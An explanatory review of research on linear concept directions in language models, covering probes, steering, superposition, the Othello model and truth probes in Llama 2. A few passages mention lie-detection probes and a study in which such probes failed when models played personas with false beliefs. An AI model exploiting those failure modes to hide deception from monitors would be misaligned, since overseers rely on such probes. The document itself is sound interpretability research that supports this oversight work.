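# Linear concept representations in language models: what has held across model families and generations

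## What it means for a concept to be represented as a direction

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that a weighted sum of those numbers often gives the value of a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a film review is favourable, how far north a city lies, or what year a person died. Geometrically, the weights form a direction in the space of possible lists, and the concept's value is how far a list lies along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts in this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

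Each of the experiments was done on particular models, and some of these, such as GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 2 (2023), have since had several successors. A direction found in one model may or may not exist in its successors. Checking whether it does requires being precise about what the original experiment found.

### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

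h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, spell out, the vector at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

In Meta's Llama 2 family, an activation holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. No single number has to mean anything on its own. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, so one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. Researchers therefore look for directions, which need not line up with any axis. Models also differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them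 use relative depth, where layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5.

### Reading a concept from activations

To look for a concept, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves one activation for each (often at the last token), and fits a linear function from activations to labels. Such a function is a linear probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is logistic regression,

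p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting chooses w and b so that p comes out near 1 for examples that have the concept and near 0 for the rest. For quantities such as latitude, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression. With the activations as the rows of a matrix A and the true values in Y, the weights are

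W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

which minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared size of the weights. The penalty makes it costlier to memorise individual examples.

An even simpler method, the difference of means, takes the average activation of examples that have the concept and subtracts the average of those that lack it: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

A toy case shows how the methods can part ways. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and suppose that truth adds 3 to the first number and does nothing else. Four false statements and their true counterparts might look like this:

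| False | True | Projection on (1, 0): false, true | Projection on (2, −1): false, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0, 3 | 0, 6 |
| (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 1, 4 | 0, 6 |
| (3, 2) | (6, 2) | 3, 6 | 4, 10 |
| (4, 4) | (7, 4) | 4, 7 | 4, 10 |

The false activations average (2, 2) and the true ones (5, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth. This direction is only a fair classifier, because something other than truth, such as sentence length, also changes the first number. For example, the false statement at (4, 4) scores higher than the true one at (3, 0). Of the 16 ways to pair a true statement with a false one, the true one scores higher in 13 and ties in 2. Counting ties as half gives 14/16, or 0.875. This is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative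 one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On these eight points, logistic regression without a penalty converges towards the direction (2, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Every false statement then scores at most 4 and every true one at least 6, so the AUROC is 1. This direction uses the second number to cancel the disturbance in the first. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this as a weakness of logistic regression, because the better classifier can be the worse estimate of the direction along which the concept varies. The paper keeps the difference of means, v, as its direction. To classify new data of the same kind as the training set, it corrects v by using σ(vᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class averages. In the toy case Σ⁻¹v is (6, −6), which also separates the classes perfectly.

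The distinction matters when someone wants to change an activation, not just read it. Adding (3, 0) to the false activation (1, 2) gives (4, 2), its true counterpart. Moving the same point along (2, −1) until its first number reaches 4 gives (4, 0.5), which is unlike anything in the table. Steering means adding a direction to the activations during a run to change what the model writes.

### Decoding, transfer and intervention

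A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it is almost no evidence that a concept is linearly decodable. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements about what Spanish words do not mean, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, some linear function will fit practically any labeling of the statements, even a random one. A claim of linear decodability therefore requires at least accuracy on held-out examples.

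High accuracy on held-out data can overstate how well the model represents a concept if the probe has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to tag parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, which it kept in every context. Because these tags are random, a probe can score well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivity, which is the gap between real and control accuracy, was 26.0 points for the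 linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though their 71.2% on random labels is also a concern. The control gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task rather trivial and unlike language. It proposes a different baseline, the control function, which seems to lead to much the same choices in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports close agreement between the two criteria on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish.

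A harder test is whether a probe transfers, meaning that it still works, in the same model, on data of a different kind from its training set. In Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model assigns to the text. When "not" is added, the correlation becomes −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to the right country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect probable wording instead of truth would therefore do well on the plain sentences, including held-out ones, but fail on the negated ones.

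Gurnee and Tegmark considered a similar confound in their maps. If a model stored only which country a place is in, a probe could still appear to recover latitude by assigning each place its country's average. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The errors on those countries roughly doubled but stayed far below chance, which they took as weak evidence that the models represent location itself.

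Neither test shows that the model uses the direction, since an activation may contain information that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers change activations while the model runs. They may steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They may erase the concept by removing the activation's component along a direction w, which leaves h − (h·w / w·w)w. Or they may copy in part of an activation from another text that differs in the concept. If the output changes in the way expected for that concept, the direction has a causal effect.

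Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged output after an erasure does not prove that the model ignored the information, because the model may have used a redundant copy. Successful steering may disturb several concepts at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use. The evidence that a direction represents a concept is much stronger when the direction both transfers well and has a specific causal effect than when it meets only one of these conditions.

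### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two readings of the claim that neural networks represent features as linear directions. On the weak reading, some of the features that networks use are linear directions. On the strong reading, all of them are. Smith considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative, because confirming some directions, however many, doesn't show how the rest of the network works. For example, a chess program might follow the rule for moving knights through a patchwork of circuits, with no direction that represents the rule. Smith later thought the essay's title was too timid and would have preferred "is wrong" to "could be wrong".

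"Linear" itself has gradations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish features that are linearly embedded in activations from features that a linear function can decode. The two can come apart under superposition, where a model packs in more directions than it has dimensions and the directions interfere. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, draw a further line among decodable features. A feature is linearly separable if some direction ranks every positive example above every negative one, by however thin a margin. It is ε-linearly represented if a linear function returns its value, 0 or 1, with an error below ε on every input. In the toy case, projecting on (1, −1) and dividing by 3 recovers truth to within one third. The margin has consequences for the network: Hänni and colleagues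 prove that later layers can readily combine two features of the ε kind into "both" or "either", while for features that are merely separable this may be impossible. (They call mere separability "weak" linear representation, which has nothing to do with Smith's weak form.)

The weak form has a defect as a scientific hypothesis, namely that no experiment can refute it. Faced with a concept that turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose to drop the general question and attach each claim to four things: a model M, a location l in it (in practice a layer), a feature f, and a distribution D of inputs. The feature comes with a measure of loss and a tolerance ε. M represents f linearly at l over D if there are weights W and an offset b such that

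average over D of loss(W·h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation at l for input x. This condition concerns only the formation of a representation. Its use is a further claim, which holds if a specified intervention on h(x) produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

An example from the survey shows how much the result can depend on the choice of feature alone. Probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the discs were instead labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The proposal also lets the experimenter choose the tolerance, ε, and a lenient ε will make nearly anything count as linear. This problem is manageable when comparing models, provided that ε, the feature and the data are the same for each model.

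### What could persist from one model to the next

Interpretability researchers regularly face new models with new activation spaces. A result in one model is not guaranteed to hold in another with different training data or architecture. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where researchers need not worry that the universe will change overnight.

The table lists the main model families in this literature. Most of the examples in its last column come from Lee and colleagues' survey. A family is one developer's line of related models, and a generation is one release within it. Many generations include both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, which is the base model after further training as an assistant.

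| Family | Developer | Selected generations | Examples of concepts studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019) | Sentiment of film reviews, days of the week |
| GPT-J, Pythia | EleutherAI | GPT-J (2021), Pythia (2023) | Factual relations, places and dates |
| Llama | Meta | Llama and Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) | Truth, places and dates, category membership |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Mistral 7B (2023) | Political perspective, days of the week |
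| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | OLMo (2024) | Factual relations |
| Gemma | Google | Gemma and Gemma 2 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025) | Large catalogues of directions found without labels |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 (2024), Qwen 3 (2025) | Refusal, sycophancy, hallucination (in Qwen 2.5) |
| Claude | Anthropic | Claude 3 (2024) | The Golden Gate Bridge, deception |

All but Claude have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can read their activations.

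Even if we can't guarantee that a finding in one model will hold in another, we may have grounds to expect it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that a finding may carry over in some respects and not in others: a component's function, its position, when it appears in training, its relations to other components, or its place in the space of weights or activations. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random initialisations of each. The heads emerged at around the same point in training, roughly 1,000 steps in, but their positions varied considerably more, even though the networks were nearly identical.

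A direction can "persist" from one model to another in three senses. The weakest is existence, which means that a new probe trained on the new model's activations can decode the concept on held-out data. The old and new vectors don't have to be similar, and they could hardly be compared entry by entry anyway, because the axes are arbitrary and the vectors often have different numbers of entries.

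A concept's direction can also behave similarly in both models. It succeeds and fails on the same other datasets, is easiest to read at a similar relative depth, and has a similar effect on the output when added to the activations. Both models can have a direction for the concept without these similarities. For example, truth probes might work very well on plain statements in both models, but only one might still work on statements containing "not".

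Finally, it may be possible to map the direction from one model to the other. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, fits a function from the old model's activations to the new model's, and applies it to the old direction. If the result works in the new model without any new labels for the concept, the two activation spaces share some structure around that concept, though how much depends on which functions the researcher allows. Such shared structure is close to what Barez and colleagues call strong universality, the idea that the internal representations of separately trained models converge on a common form. They judge this idea less well supported than the weaker one that models converge on similar algorithms. They also note that recent studies have found the usual evidence for strong universality, similarity scores between whole sets of activations, to be fragile.

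## Word vectors and the first transformer probes, 2013 to 2022

Before transformers, language models usually gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the differences between these vectors carried meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen).

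Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with man at (1, 4), woman at (3, 4), king at (2, 8) and queen at (5, 8). Then king − man + woman is (2 − 1 + 3, 8 − 4 + 4) = (4, 8). No word has exactly this vector, so the analogy test picks the word with the highest cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Queen scores 0.995, woman 0.984, and king and man 0.976. With real vectors, king, man or woman would often score highest, so the tests normally exclude them.

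The vector v(woman) − v(man) is a difference of means with a single example on each side, and an analogy question tests whether the same vector works on a second pair. It does work for some relations. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored about 75% on the early analogy questions, which drew heavily on capital cities and regular inflections. In 2016 Anna Gladkova and colleagues published BATS, a broader benchmark of 40 relations, including many based on word formation and on word meaning, such as synonyms and parts of wholes. GloVe's accuracy on BATS was below 30%, as Lee and colleagues recount in their survey.

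Results from a much later model hint at the same split. According to the survey's table of results, experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 found directions for gender, plurals, translation and country–capital pairs, but none for the part–whole relation. These experiments used different methods from the analogy test, so they don't replicate it.

### Probing BERT and GPT-2

In a transformer, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. Kawin Ethayarajh (2019) compared the activations of the same word in many sentences and found that, in BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of their variance on average. (BERT, released by Google in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the text that came before.) Researchers therefore turned from arithmetic on word vectors to probes on activations, and these probes could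 decode parts of speech, grammatical roles and types of named entity.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) went after something larger, the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. In such a tree, links join each word to the words that depend on it, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Their probe looks for a matrix B such that, for every pair of words i and j,

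|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ the tree distance between i and j.

In "dogs chase cats", the verb links to both nouns, so the nouns are two links apart. If B sends "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 between the verb and each noun and 2 between the nouns, which matches the number of links. The unsquared distance between the nouns would be only 1.41. When each link is a unit step along its own perpendicular axis, words n links apart have a squared distance of n by Pythagoras' theorem.

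The probe recovered roughly four fifths of the links from the larger BERT model and about three fifths from word vectors passed through an untrained network, so much of the score, but not all, doesn't depend on learned grammar. The result also extends the idea of a concept as a direction. Although B is linear, the tree occupies a subspace rather than a single direction, and reading it requires a squared distance.

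These probes left open whether BERT used any of this information to predict words. Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its labels, but not whether later layers use the information it decodes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased linearly decodable properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much erasing that property worsened the predictions. A high probing score for syntax is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on syntax.

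### More features than dimensions

Probing found many decodable properties without explaining why they should be linear, or how a vector with a few thousand numbers could hold all of them. The usual explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that made the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" popular. In their account, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an activation is the sum

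h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

A feature stored along a direction is easy for the next layer to use. A neuron in that layer (one hidden unit of an MLP) takes a weighted sum of the activation's components and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so its weights can pick out the feature in one step. If the feature were stored nonlinearly, the network would need extra layers to extract it first.

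An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these almost perpendicular directions, which causes interference: each active feature also registers faintly along the directions of the others.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

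A calculation shows why rarity makes the difference. Take five vectors of length 1.203 pointing to the corners of a pentagon, and read feature i as ReLU(Wᵢ·h − 0.447), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Features present | Reading of features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

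When only one feature is present, the readout recovers it exactly because the subtraction removes the interference. When two neighbouring features are present, their readout values are too high. When features 1 and 3 are present, neither is recovered, and the readout wrongly indicates feature 2. If each feature is present half the time, two or more are present together in 81% of cases, which makes the pentagon a poor choice. If each is present a tenth of the time, that falls to 8%, and storing five features instead of two can be worth the occasional error.

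Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending this from toy networks to real ones. Their sum also has two implications that can be tested in a language model. Strengthening a concept should lengthen its vector without changing the direction, and combining two concepts should add their vectors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both. One vector steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered towards their own task steered towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may not correspond to anything the model computes in normal use. Hewitt replies that nobody has yet defined a "natural" direction in a way that would rule them out.

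### Do single neurons already carry one concept?

Superposition also seemed to explain why single neurons had long been hard to interpret. Some looked meaningful, such as a 2017 neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews, but many responded to unrelated things. The standard example, repeated in Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network has more features than neurons, some mixing is unavoidable. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

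In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original InceptionV1 examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, keeping the data and size the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

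For language models, the essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing, which is a serious qualification to the 90% figure.

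Two further results support the same conclusion without depending on those percentages. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

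One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so each neuron has its own direction. Shone and Dunlap found that these directions steer models about as well as trained steering vectors do, though the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

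The objections are partly about scale. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models at the same rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so there are far more neurons to read even if each one is readable. Other critics doubt the whole case. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

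Superposition remains in the residual stream, where most of the probes in this literature work, because those 286,000 neurons all write into a stream of a few thousand dimensions and their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but little in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make a related point about reading a network's weights. Even with a perfect list of features, large weights could connect features that never occur together, because all of them share the stream. The dispute is therefore about whether the network's own neurons supply a good list of directions, and it does not affect the evidence that a probe can find a direction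 for truth or latitude.

### Othello and the choice of variable

The Othello model, a small GPT, provided an early test of the hypothesis in which the correct answers were known exactly. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained it only on sequences of moves, without showing it the board, and then tried to decode which squares held black and white discs. Probes with a hidden layer succeeded and linear probes did poorly, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

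Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", which brought linear probes to 99% accuracy. The relative labels suit the model's task because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players.

Labeling discs as black or white gives the same information as labeling them as mine or yours, given whose turn it is, but only the second description is linear. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t is +1. Suppose a linear score am + bt + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. But the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative.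 No linear probe on m and t can satisfy both conditions, which shows that a concept can look nonlinear because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

Someone free to keep redefining the features could rescue the linear representation hypothesis from almost any failure. In the Othello case, though, the new labels had independent support. Nanda and colleagues used the "mine" and "yours" directions to change a disc's owner in the model's activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

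## True and false statements in Llama 2 and its contemporaries, 2022 to 2024

The Othello researchers could check their probes against the known state of the board. Truth in ordinary language is harder to isolate because true sentences also tend to be more probable and more widely believed than false ones, and a probe can score well by detecting either property. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed a truth direction, showed that early probes failed on sentences as simple as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and then explained much of that failure.

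### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes. To avoid this, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS trains a probe to satisfy a rule of logic instead of matching labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one is true, so the probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1.

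The easiest difference to find between the texts is the ending itself. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. It then fits a linear probe p by minimising the average, over all questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term, consistency, penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term, confidence, adds a penalty of 0.25 in that case. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of almost zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

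Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The researchers also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model's activations held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). CCS therefore seems to recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's output is wrong, though the drop in accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar format, since correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model tested that shares the next-token design of Llama and its successors, while a labelled probe reached 78.1%.

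The loss has a deeper problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize it by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. If the probe outputs 1 and 0 for the two texts when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero, just as they are for a perfect truth probe.

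The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training would find them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. CCS's accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels can also fail when characters are involved. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight earlier lie-detection probes failed when models played personas with false beliefs.

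In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined why CCS works by training it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one term at a time. On statements about cities, the consistency term, which expresses the logic of truth, gave 70% accuracy alone, while the confidence term alone gave 98%. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in cleanly built pairs, truth is often one of those directions. On two harder datasets, about causes and about whether one sentence implies another, the full method stayed near chance.

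### Classifiers that failed on "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements labelled true or false on six topics, including cities, animals and companies. They trained a classifier on a model's internal states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, and 83% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When prompted with a few labelled examples, OPT-6.7B itself classified about 54% of statements correctly.

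Leaving out a topic is a real test of transfer, and the classifier also passed a check with shuffled labels, fitting only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. But it was a network with three hidden layers, so its success doesn't show that the language model represents truth as a linear direction. It also did worse on 245 statements generated by OPT, with accuracy between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. Raising the threshold for classifying a statement as true brought accuracy at the best layer to 71%.

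The six topics had one thing in common: their statements seldom contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on the 30B model of the first Llama generation and tested it on negated statements:

| Test statements | Accuracy across three late layers |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
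| Companies | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | 43–56% |

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

The classifier labeled 37% of the negated sentences correctly, while random guessing would get half of them right. It must therefore have been relying on something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but with falsehood in negated ones.

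CCS did no better on these statements, scoring 50–57%. In the last layer, its probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average. CCS can succeed on simple statements, since Schouten and Bloem got 99% on cities with the full method. They used a linear probe on a middle layer, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann reported results from late layers, using a probe with a hidden layer. The models and data also differed, so it's unclear which of these differences mattered.

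Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that better data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only sentences they know to be true or false, and for those, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Logical consistency can't separate these properties either, because the probabilities that a sentence is and isn't "true and commonly believed" sum to 1, just as the probabilities that it is true and false do.

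### Simple statements in three sizes of Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark responded with statements that had little ambiguity. Their main sets cover which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made an opposite version of each set by inserting "not" or by replacing "larger" with "smaller". Two more sets join city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that the whole statement is true half the time. They also tested on about 37,600 statements from earlier work, some of them ambiguous or malformed.

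The negated sets also help test whether probes detect truth or only text probability. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between truth and probability is 0.95 for plain Spanish words, but −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish words. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a "likely" set of 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained on this set did well on plain Spanish words but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

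Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find out where to place their probes. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run on the same text with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

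Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first probably represents the city. The second covers the statement's final word and full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request to judge it. The third directly encodes the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took their activations from the second group, at layer 15 for the 13B model. The 70B model showed this pattern for cities but not for Spanish words.

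They first looked at the activations through principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. The number comparisons came out differently at each size:

- **7B:** statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- **13B:** true and false statements separated, but along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller".
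- **70B:** both kinds separated along a shared direction.

A direction for "the first number is bigger" would produce the 13B pattern, because the first number is bigger in true "larger" statements and in false "smaller" ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded from three models in a single generation that larger models represent more abstract concepts linearly. They saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model, where the truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

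The transfer results were much better than Levinstein and Herrmann's. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" statements classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whether trained by logistic regression, difference of means or CCS. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, as expected if opposites cancel features such as "the first number is bigger". Difference of means, used here without its covariance correction, was less accurate than the other methods at 7B but about as accurate at the larger sizes.

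The methods differed more in their causal effects. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the middle group of activations while the model judged Spanish translations, having scaled it so that, by the probe's measure, it turned an average false statement into an average true one. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect on false statements is

(D after the addition − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

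If D were normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, and adding the direction raised D for false statements to 0.2, the effect would be 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

| Training set and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
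|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" texts, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the direction found by difference of means changed the answers far more than the one found by logistic regression, although both classified Spanish translations as true or false about equally well. In the 70B model, the difference in effect was smaller, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger effect.

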